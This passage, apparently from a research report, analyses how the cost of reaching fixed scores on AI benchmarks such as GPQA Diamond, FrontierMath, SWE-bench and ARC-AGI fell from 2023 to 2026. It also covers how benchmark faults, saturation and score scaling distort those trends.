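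| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer, with a human expert as backup | May 2024 to February 2025 | 24.5-fold on MATH-500, 3.2-fold on AIME 2024 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run | April 2024 to autumn 2025 | 4.7- to 11.7-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Completing a task | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens, across the whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold |

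The most dramatic figures come from the Epoch AI price study. For each benchmark, Cottier and colleagues took each record score, listed the cheapest models that matched it over time, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the token price. The slowest fall was 9-fold a year, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. That fit uses four models released over seven months, during which the price fell 63-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The 900-fold figure is roughly what the fitted pace would amount to over a whole year.

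The 21 trends in the study share only 36 distinct price observations, and nine of the trends end with Phi 4, a small and very cheap Microsoft model released in December 2024. Fitting a line can also substantially change the estimated rate of price decline. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Phi 4, the token price of matching GPT-4's GPQA score fell by an average of 27-fold a year when calculated from the first and last points, but by 40-fold a year when calculated from the fitted line.

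Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures: they priced whole runs, which counts the extra tokens that newer models write; their data start in April 2024 and miss the earliest price cuts; and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason has become more important. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text in runs with reasoning turned on, so token price is a poor guide to the cost of such a run. Cottier and colleagues had left out reasoning models for this reason. They also checked six trends against the actual cost of evaluation, and in the largest discrepancy, cost fell 200-fold while token price fell 400-fold. That twofold gap is too small to explain the difference between their median fall of 50-fold and the 5.3-fold fall on GPQA, so the period and the choice of models must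 matter as well.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, used a measure that puts cost and score into one number:

**cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct**

A model that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and using it in practice requires being able to recognise a correct answer. For each problem, the frontier is the lowest cost-of-pass among all the available models and a human expert, whose success rate the researchers took to be close to 100%. They tested ten models and fitted the frontier cost over time with a curve that decays towards a floor. The part above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. Those are 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold reductions a year.

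The expert's fee explains much of the slow fall in cost on AIME. The published averages fit a fee of about $20 a problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, averages $15.33 a problem, which equals the expert's fee for 23 of the 30 problems, averaged over all 30. OpenAI's o3-mini averages $2.03, close to the figure for three problems. The cost fell mostly because models left fewer problems for the expert, and cheaper tokens contributed little. Cost-of-pass is therefore useful for comparing AI with human labour, but it cannot distinguish the cheap end of the frontier from the expensive end.

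Erol and colleagues offer a possible reason why GPQA depends more on spending than mathematics does. They removed one type of model at a time from the frontier calculation and measured how much adding it back lowered the frontier cost. Large general-purpose models lowered it by a third on GPQA, but by only about 0.1% on either mathematics test. Reasoning models lowered it by 81% on AIME and 50% on GPQA. Science questions require stored knowledge, which larger and more expensive models have more of, while cheap models can learn to reason through a mathematics problem. On GPQA, the frontier cost also dropped sharply with the first few models and then levelled off, much as the capped scores later did.

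Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) revised its earlier figures, giving a very rough estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It described the earlier price study as less than ideal because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination. In its example from FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

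In September 2026, Epoch published the more rigorous analysis promised in the same article. Zhu describes the underlying work, by Emberson and Roodman, as extending the threshold method to the cost of completing tasks. It covers different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and they found that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye give the same rate in the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. That rate is close to the AIME estimate and within the range implied by the two GPQA regressions.

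Zhu measured prices across the whole market, as a statistics office would, while the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. His quality-adjusted index of token prices fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), and he could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. These results can differ from those of the other studies without contradicting them, because most models on sale are not the cheapest for their quality and their prices barely move after launch. His task costs also rest on token counts from the summer of 2026, applied to all earlier months, and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. He says himself that these data are too limited to test the 13-fold figure.

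### Signs of a change in pace

Work from 2026 has mostly reused the price-capped results without repeating them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, uses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms alone cut the price of a given GPQA score 3.2-fold a year. They derived it from open-weight models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fits a new trend to SWE-bench Verified and finds that the odds of solving a task grow 5.8-fold a year, or 1.76 logits, well above the 1.0 for record holders in the earlier data. The fit does not control for price, so the difference could reflect faster progress, higher spending or a different choice of models.

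Evidence that prices are falling faster than before is mixed. When Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI removed data from before January 2024, their median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, even for scores that models had reached before then. They took this as a sign of recent acceleration. However, the shorter series have fewer points, and many end with the same very cheap model. Gundlach and colleagues' later and much larger dataset shows slower falls over an overlapping period, though continued acceleration should have produced faster ones.

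Zhu is the only one of these researchers to publish a month-by-month account that runs into 2026, and in it his index falls in steps rather than smoothly. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025. The February drop came with new reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the September drop came with the small versions of GPT-5. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Because there are so few steps, the measured pace depends heavily on whether a period includes one.

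Cheap models nevertheless seem to have kept up with the best ones in 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* finds that current budget models match the flagships of one quarter earlier on most professional and agent benchmarks. A lag that short would be unlikely if cheap models had stopped improving, as they appeared to on GPQA in 2025. Both findings may be right, since GPQA tests knowledge and the newer benchmarks test multi-step work.

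Gundlach and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone could let the slope of the second regression change partway through and see whether the pace of progress at a fixed cost changed. But two slopes would be hard to estimate from eighteen months of data, and GPQA and AIME are now so close to saturation that results from newer models would add little. A longer test needs a benchmark that was still hard in 2026 and whose operators recorded the cost of each run from the start.

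## How near-perfect and near-zero scores distort the frontier

The same improvement adds many points to a score in the middle of a test's range and few near either end. A gain of one logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, which raises a score of 50% to 73%, but 90% only to 96% and 2% only to 5%. Cheap and expensive systems usually score quite differently on the same test, so a chart in percentage points can show one end of the frontier improving much faster than the other when both are improving equally fast in logits.

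Suppose a cheap system scores 50% on an easy test and an expensive one scores 90%, and both gain one logit over a year. On a harder test that lowers every score by 3.9 logits, the two systems would start at 2% and 15.5%.

| | Cheap system | Expensive system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 50% to 73% (+23 points) | 90% to 96% (+6 points) |
| Hard test | 2% to 5% (+3 points) | 15.5% to 33.3% (+18 points) |

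On the easy test, progress appears stalled at the expensive end of the frontier and fast at the cheap end. The pattern is reversed on the hard test.

### GPQA Diamond from 39% to 96%

GPQA Diamond has been in use long enough to show both effects. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in 2023, though Epoch's figure is 33%. For later years, Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists scores, token prices and average token counts for 138 models on its *GPQA Diamond* results page.

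The table below gives the record score and the best score within each of two per-question budgets, with logits in brackets. Costs are calculated using the output price for every token, which overstates them somewhat, and the prices listed in September 2026, so they are approximate for earlier years.

| Date | Record | Under 1.5 cents | Under 0.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4, 39.0% (−0.45) | GPT-3.5, 30.6% (−0.82) | GPT-3.5, 30.6% (−0.82) |
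| End of 2024 | o1, 73.2% (1.01) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 58.3% (0.34) | DeepSeek V3, 54.5% (0.18) |
| End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 91.7% (2.40) | Grok 4 Fast, 85.4% (1.76) | Grok 4 Fast, 85.4% (1.76) |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.5% (3.04) | MiniMax-M3, 92.7% (2.54) | GLM 5.3 Flash, 86.4% (1.85) |

The record score's gains slowed much less in logits than in percentage points. The record rose 34 points in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 4 in the first eight months of 2026, or 1.45, 1.39 and 0.65 in logits. The best score within the 1.5-cent budget rose 27 points in 2025, about 1.5 times the record's gain, but in logits the two gains were nearly equal.

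The best score within the half-cent budget hardly moved in 2026. At 86%, it still had plenty of room to rise, so the ceiling can't be the reason. The flattening resembles what Gundlach and colleagues found under their price caps a year earlier. DeepSeek V4 Flash could overturn this result. It scored 89.9%, but Vals AI lists no token count for it, and it would fit the budget only if it used fewer than about 4,200 tokens a question. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the record and the best half-cent score fell from 19 to 9 percentage points but widened from 0.82 to 1.20 logits.

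The floor is 25%, because each question has four options and a model can guess. The standard correction for guessing, (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, turns GPT-4's 39% into 19% and GPT-3.5's 31% into 7%. On the raw scores, the record gained 1.45 logits in 2024 and the half-cent budget gained 1.00. After the correction, both gained about 2.1, so guessing may explain the whole difference. But corrected scores this close to the floor are sensitive to small errors. GPT-3.5's score has a standard error of about three points, and an error of that size could put the half-cent budget's gain as low as 1.6 logits or as high as 3.0.

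By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. That is not necessarily an advance on Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.5%, since Artificial Analysis scores Gemini 3.8 Flash about a point higher than Vals AI does. Astra scored slightly lower, at 96.1%, on a higher effort setting.

### When the best possible score is below 100%

Some test questions are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts the faults into ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and bad grading, such as a program accepting "4" but rejecting "4.00". Because of these faults, a model that answers every question correctly will score less than 100%.

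GPQA Diamond seems to have few such faults, but the best models are now so close to the top that a few matter. Experts who rechecked the test for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with the original authors on seven of the 198 questions. If the authors were wrong on all seven, a perfect model would score 96.5%, which is practically the record. The logit can allow for this by becoming ln(p ÷ (c − p)), where c is the highest possible score. Here are the gains between the end of 2025 and September 2026 on all three scales:

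| | Record | Under 1.5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Logits, ceiling at 100% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Logits, ceiling at 96.5% | 1.60 | 1.16 |

The cheap end of the frontier improved twice as fast as the expensive end, about as fast, or more slowly, depending on the scale and on how seven disputed questions are handled. It is hard to know which score ceiling is right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched for wrong answer keys by comparing how weak and strong models respond, and flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. On these, weak models answer almost at random, while strong models agree on an option that the key marks wrong. The paper treats the keys as correct and the strong models' choice as a well-made trap, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern.

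FrontierMath had far more faults, and they went unnoticed for longer. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had once rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later allowed for errors in 10% of problems and called that conservative. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By June the figure was 42%. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose across the board.

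In Tiers 1–3, which hold most of the problems, 128 of 300 were faulty. If correct answers to the faulty problems could not earn marks, the highest possible score was 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored a record 50% on these tiers. The model may therefore have been solving about 87% of the sound problems, although its score appeared to leave half the test's range unused. Claude Fable 5 scored the same 87% on the corrected tiers in June. This comparison is rough, because the sound problems may have been easier and some faulty ones may still have been passable. But it suggests that the old version was already limiting the best models' scores in March, while a cheap model scoring 10% would have lost little.

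The correction had a large effect on Tier 4, the hardest group. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the change, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the new score at about 75%. At 35%, GPT-5.5 had solved about 17 of the 48 private problems. The correction can account for nearly all of the jump only if the model solved all 12 corrected problems, which would give it 29 of the 41 that remain, or 71%. Some of the jump may come from differences in how the two tests were run.

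SWE-bench Verified also has a low ceiling, though models can exceed it by recalling memorized solutions. In the six months to February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers audited the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function by a name that the problem report never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the report describes only one.

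If all 82 problems were impossible, the ceiling would be about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the problem report left out. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. One of these was Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, so contamination isn't limited to expensive models. An extra point near the top of this test may therefore reflect material in a model's training data.

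### What the remedies leave unrepaired

The logit scale accounts for a known ceiling but makes scores near it noisier. The standard error of a score s on n questions is about √(s(1 − s) ÷ n). For GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, it falls from 3.6 percentage points at a score of 50% to 1.5 at 95.5%, but in logits it rises from 0.14 to 0.34. If the two record scores are independent, the record's gain of 0.65 logits in 2026 has a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 1.5. The true uncertainty is probably a little smaller because both models answered the same questions.

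A perfect score has an infinite logit, so it can't be plotted on a logit scale. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which relays Epoch's results, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026. A common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong answer to every model's count. With 41 problems, that puts the record about 2.5 logits above Claude Fable 5's 88% in June. Adding a tenth of each instead makes the rise about 4.1 logits, so this test can't show how fast the record moved that summer.

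A plot of error rates, which Gundlach and colleagues used for GPQA Diamond, is easier to read than a logit plot. On a logarithmic axis, a fall from 8% to 4% takes up as much space as a fall from 80% to 40%, so progress among the highest scores stays visible. In 2026 the lowest error rate on GPQA Diamond fell from 8.3% to 4.5%, and the lowest within a 1.5-cent budget fell from 14.6% to 7.3%. Plotting error rates doesn't help with hard tests, where a cheap model that goes from 2% to 5% has more than doubled its score but lowered its error rate only from 98% to 95%. Faulty questions also keep the error rate from reaching zero, so the line levels off even though the models may still be improving.

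Composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index reduce the distortion from near-perfect and near-zero scores by combining easy and hard tests. But Epoch's formula assumes that scores on every benchmark can approach 100%. If a test's true ceiling is 57% or 84%, this assumption can make the best models look weaker than they are, while barely affecting models far below the ceiling. Commercial indices that change their tests between versions also produce scores that can't be compared directly across those versions.

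A harder replacement test gives scores room to rise again, but it may have its own faults. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

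With 30% of tasks broken, the sound tasks could contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had lax tests that accepted incomplete fixes, so faults can raise a score as well as cap it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

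A new or repaired test also starts a new time series. A FrontierMath score from March 2026 can't go on the same line as one from July unless someone reruns the older model. Changing the harness can have the same effect, even if the questions stay the same. Epoch upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. It reran only key models, and the default chart on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. This is a serious loss for a fixed-budget line, because the cheap models of 2024 and 2025 are its baseline.

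### How retiring solved tests favours the expensive end

Evaluators usually retire a test when they can no longer tell the best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models have statistically similar scores, close to the highest yet reached. Its index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in that gap. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. On Vals AI's final results for GPQA Diamond, the formula gives about 0.97.

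The top five models' scores don't show how much cheap models can still improve. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new releases because performance has saturated. When it stopped, the highest-scoring model got 4.5% of answers wrong and the best half-cent model got 13.6% wrong. If a half-cent model reaches 95% next year, Vals AI's results will not show it.

Over several generations of tests, this produces a lasting bias. Suppose each test stays in use while the record climbs from 10% to 90%, and cheap systems are always 2.2 logits behind. The cheap systems then climb from about 1% to 50%. Both gain 4.4 logits, but the record gains 80 percentage points and the cheap systems gain 49. The cheap systems gain their next 40 points after evaluators have moved to a harder test, where cheap systems start again at about 1%. Converting the scores to logits doesn't fully solve this, because a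 score near 1% gives almost no information about a system's rate of progress.

Running new cheap models on retired tests would fill the gap at little cost. For example, at September 2026 prices, GLM 5.3 Flash could answer all 198 GPQA Diamond questions for less than a dollar.

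## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: two years of cost per task

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of visual puzzles with one of the longest public records of what each score cost. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs them, began requiring a cost with every result in December 2024. An ARC-AGI-1 score that cost about $27 per task that month cost 2 cents or less per task by July 2026. Most of that drop came in the last nine months of the period, and the evidence that the decline sped up is stronger for cheap systems than for expensive ones.

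### The puzzles and the chart

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and a rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every task follows its own rule and requires only ideas that children acquire before about age four, such as objects and simple counting. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, many of which have several steps or depend on context. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task and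 that the average test-taker scored 60%.

ARC Prize cares about cost because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By that definition, a program that finds the answer by trying an enormous number of rules doesn't show much intelligence. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that simple enumeration of this kind had reached up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years before OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%. It also reports, for comparison, that ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a task.

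The leaderboard covers three kinds of system: reasoning models at each effort setting, models that answer without reasoning, and competition entries built specifically for these puzzles and run on a fixed computing budget. All three appear on one chart, so its frontier can include systems that are useless for any other task.

ARC Prize marks a task wrong if a model fails to produce an answer. Its $10,000 limit for charted runs is about $83 a task for a run of 120 tasks. ARC Prize notes that some costs are provisional estimates based on the price of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The note probably refers to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, so the Deep Think costs below may be approximate.

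### What o3-preview cost

The record starts in December 2024, when OpenAI let ARC Prize test o3-preview, an unreleased reasoning model, on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The model scored 75.7% with six samples (separate attempts) per task, using 33.5 million tokens, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, using 5.7 billion tokens.

Published costs for the larger run range from $3,400 to $20,000 a task. They differ because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so each estimate borrows another model's token price. The token counts make it easy to recalculate:

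| Assumed price per million tokens | Six samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|
| About $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| $80, the price of o3-pro | $27 | $4,560 |
| About $600, the price of o1-pro | $200 | $34,000 |

Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* pairs $200 for the small run with $3,400 for the large one. Those figures can't both be right, because the large run used about 172 times as much computing. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives $200 and $20,000, and the second number doesn't match any of these token prices. ARC Prize moved to o3-pro's price in December 2025, which gives $27 and $4,560. These are the best figures available, since o3-pro is the closest thing to o3-preview that OpenAI did sell, but they are still estimates. (One row of ARC Prize's own table, for the six-sample run on public tasks, still appears to use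 the o1-pro price.)

The choice of price affects which runs belong on the chart. The six-sample run cost $2,680 in total at o3-pro's price, within the $10,000 limit, but would have cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's. The 1,024-sample run is far over the limit at any of the three prices.

### The frontier at three budgets

The next two tables show the best score that general-purpose models, or systems built around them, achieved within each of three budgets. They leave out competition entries. "At least" means the score carries over from an earlier date or a smaller budget, and a better system may have been available. These lower bounds are loosest in the column for the smallest budget. A dash means ARC Prize's report from that month gave costs only for o3-preview.

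**ARC-AGI-1**

| Date | Up to $0.20 | Up to $2 | Up to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | — | — | o3-preview, 75.7% ($27) |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 33.3% ($0.04) | o3, 60.8% ($0.50) | o3-preview, 75.7% ($27) |
| December 2025 | At least 33.3% | At least 60.8% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% ($11.64) |
| February 2026 | At least 33.3% | Claude Opus 4.6, 93.0% ($1.88) | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 96% ($7.17) |
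| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 89.0% ($0.02) | At least 93.0% | At least 96% |

**ARC-AGI-2**

| Date | Up to $0.20 | Up to $2 | Up to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1.3% ($0.004) | Claude Opus 4, 8.6% ($1.93) | Claude Opus 4, 8.6% ($1.93) |
| Early December 2025 | At least 1.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% ($0.81) | Poetiq, 54.0% ($30.57) |
| Late December 2025 | At least 1.3% | GPT-5.2, 52.9% ($1.90) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% ($15.72) |
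| February 2026 | At least 1.3% | At least 52.9% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% ($13.62) |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 61.4% ($0.04) | At least 61.4% | At least 84.6% |

In June 2025, nine of the 14 systems in ARC Prize's table were on the ARC-AGI-1 frontier, from GPT-4.1 Nano (0% for a fifth of a cent per task) to o3-preview. The released version of o3, which OpenAI confirmed was a different model from the preview, scored 60.8% for 50 cents. It dominated o3-pro, which cost eight times as much and scored 59.3%.

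ARC-AGI-2 hardly had a frontier. The cheapest entry in the table comes from launch figures reported by eWeek. *ARC-AGI-2* treats any score below 5% as noise, and even the 8.6% from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 amounts to about ten of 120 puzzles.

The ARC-AGI-2 record changed most sharply in December 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that on 5 December the best commercial model was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Poetiq, a start-up, had scored higher by running Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, which proposes a solution, checks it against the example grids and tries again. The loop raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31, a factor of 38.

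Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. It beat Opus 4.5 on both score and cost, and came within about a point of Poetiq's score for a sixteenth of the price. GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than Poetiq at about half the cost. It scored 1.3 points more than GPT-5.2, about one or two puzzles, but cost eight times as much.

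Refinement loops around the new model then extended the expensive end of the frontier. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported on 25 December that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, for under $8. On the hidden tasks, a system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 72.9% at $38.99 a task.

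The same system cost only $19.69 a task on the public set. The paper attributes the difference mainly to unreliable service: even in the cheaper run, 84% of the system's calls to GPT-5.2 failed, and retries probably raised the cost of the hidden tasks further. Costs on this leaderboard can therefore depend on how reliable a provider's service was during the run. By February, Gemini 3 Deep Think had dominated the system, scoring 84.6% at $13.62 a task.

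On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of running the record holder fell from $4,560 a task in December 2024 to $11.64 a year later and $7.17 in February 2026. On the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, by contrast, record holders became more expensive to run. The first ARC-AGI-1 record was a demonstration that made over a thousand attempts per puzzle, far more than any later entry. On ARC-AGI-2, where the first record holder was an ordinary commercial model, the record holder's cost rose about sixteenfold in the second half of 2025 before falling.

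The largest single step at the cheap end of these tables comes from a small Chinese open-weight model. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for 2 cents per task and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for 4 cents, both at maximum effort. The ARC-AGI-2 score matches the human average of 60% for less than a hundredth of the $5 that ARC Prize paid people, though the human average may come from a different selection of tasks.

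By the end of July, DeepSeek's cheaper model dominated two other open-weight models from mid-2026 on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, scored 77.0% at $0.19 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and 22.8% at $0.25 on ARC-AGI-2. Inkling, which Thinking Machines released on 15 July, scored 79.5% at $0.30 and 36.5% at $0.64.

It also overtook attempts to improve open-weight models' results through better harnesses. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a pipeline that scored 57.5% for $0.25 and a more elaborate version that scored 67.25% for $0.62, both without training on the puzzles. The protocols differ, so the comparison is rough, but there is little doubt about which approach is ahead when one scores more than 20 points higher at a thirtieth of the cost.

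At still lower prices, the frontier consists of tiny purpose-trained networks such as *BDH-CQ* (2026), which scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for less than a tenth of a cent each.

### The 390-fold fall

The best-known claim about these costs is that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 became 390 times cheaper in one year. It compares o3-preview's 1,024-sample run (87.5% for $4,560) with GPT-5.2 Pro (90.5% for $11.64). Vahdati and colleagues repeat the figure in their survey but add that it "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning the newer model made far fewer attempts at each puzzle.

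The six-sample run shows that the survey's point is right as a matter of accounting. Going from 1,024 samples to six cut o3-preview's cost about 170-fold. GPT-5.2 Pro then cost 2.3 times less than the six-sample run, which brings the total reduction to about 390-fold (170 × 2.3).

The factor of 390, however, leaves out why o3-preview needed the extra samples. With six samples it scored only 75.7%, and it took about a thousand more to reach 87.5%. Only a better model could pass that score without them. The improvement is easier to see at similar prices. In December 2024, $27 per task was enough for 75.7%, and a year later $12 was enough for 90.5%. That is a gain of 1.1 logits for less than half the money, which is substantial but far less dramatic than a factor of 390.

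The 390-fold drop in the cost of a fixed score is so large because it was measured at the expensive end of the frontier, where the curve was nearly flat and extra spending raised the score least. The additional samples there added 0.81 logits for a 170-fold rise in cost, or about 0.36 logits per tenfold rise. At that slope, a model that scores 0.81 logits higher at every cost can match the old top score for 1/170 of the cost.

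The size of the fall also depends on the price ARC Prize assigned to o3-preview. At $60 per million tokens, the fall would be about 290-fold, and at o1-pro's price, about 2,900-fold.

The price of the six-sample score is a better guide, because a buyer might actually pay for six attempts. By early November 2025, a system by Eric Pang, which has a language model write and improve small programs, had scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for $2.56 a task. A rival system by Jeremy Berman scored 79.6% for $8.42, as *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports. The price of matching o3-preview's 75.7% had therefore fallen about tenfold in eleven months, close to Emberson and Roodman's general estimate of 13-fold a year.

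### The competition at about 20 cents a task

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Entries run offline on fixed hardware, so they all have the same computing budget. In 2025 each entry got about $50 of computing on four Nvidia L4 chips, double the computing of the year before. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks at $0.20 a task. NVARC trained its system on many synthetic puzzles, and the system then trained further on each new puzzle's examples before answering.

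*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the 2026 limit as four L4 chips for at most 12 hours, with no internet access. One run covers 240 hidden tasks, so if the computing is still worth about $50, each task costs about 21 cents. The leaderboard's notes divide $50 by 120 tasks, which would give 42 cents, but 21 cents fits better because each run covers two sets of 120. Within the limit, a mid-sized open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, can generate about 21 million tokens, or 62,000 for each test grid, which is enough for one long attempt at every grid but not two.

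Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won in December 2026 with a score of 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% target. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Neither account explains how Chen's system works, but the winning entries are open source, so the method should become clear.

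*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard under the same limit. Several copies of an open-weight language model work on a puzzle separately, each writing and testing a program to transform the grid. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers.

The original model has 176 billion parameters, far too many for the four chips. The team removed some of its parts, stored many of the rest at three bits per number, and retrained the smaller version to imitate the original. One of the team's final submissions also used reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices combined, none of them decisive alone.

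This outcome went against the organisers' forecast. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that better engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap, but that the efficiency gap still required new science. Ten months later four teams had reached the target within the efficiency limit. Frieder's account suggests that at least one leading team did so with a much better open model and a lot of engineering.

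A competition entry shows that a 91% score is possible for about 20 cents, but not that a general-purpose model can do the same at that price. The 20 cents covers only running the system, and a buyer who wanted similar results on another kind of problem would have to pay again for training and months of engineering. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on the competition's hardware, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 without such preparation, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The gap between the two scores roughly indicates how much specialisation can add, though Chen may have started from a different model.

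At least one specialised system, however, transferred to ARC-AGI-2 about as well as a general one. The 2024 competition winner scored 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, while OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, a general model, scored 53.0% and 3.0%. The 2026 entry that Frieder describes started from a general open-weight model, so progress in the contest now partly reflects progress in cheap general models.

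### At which prices the pace rose

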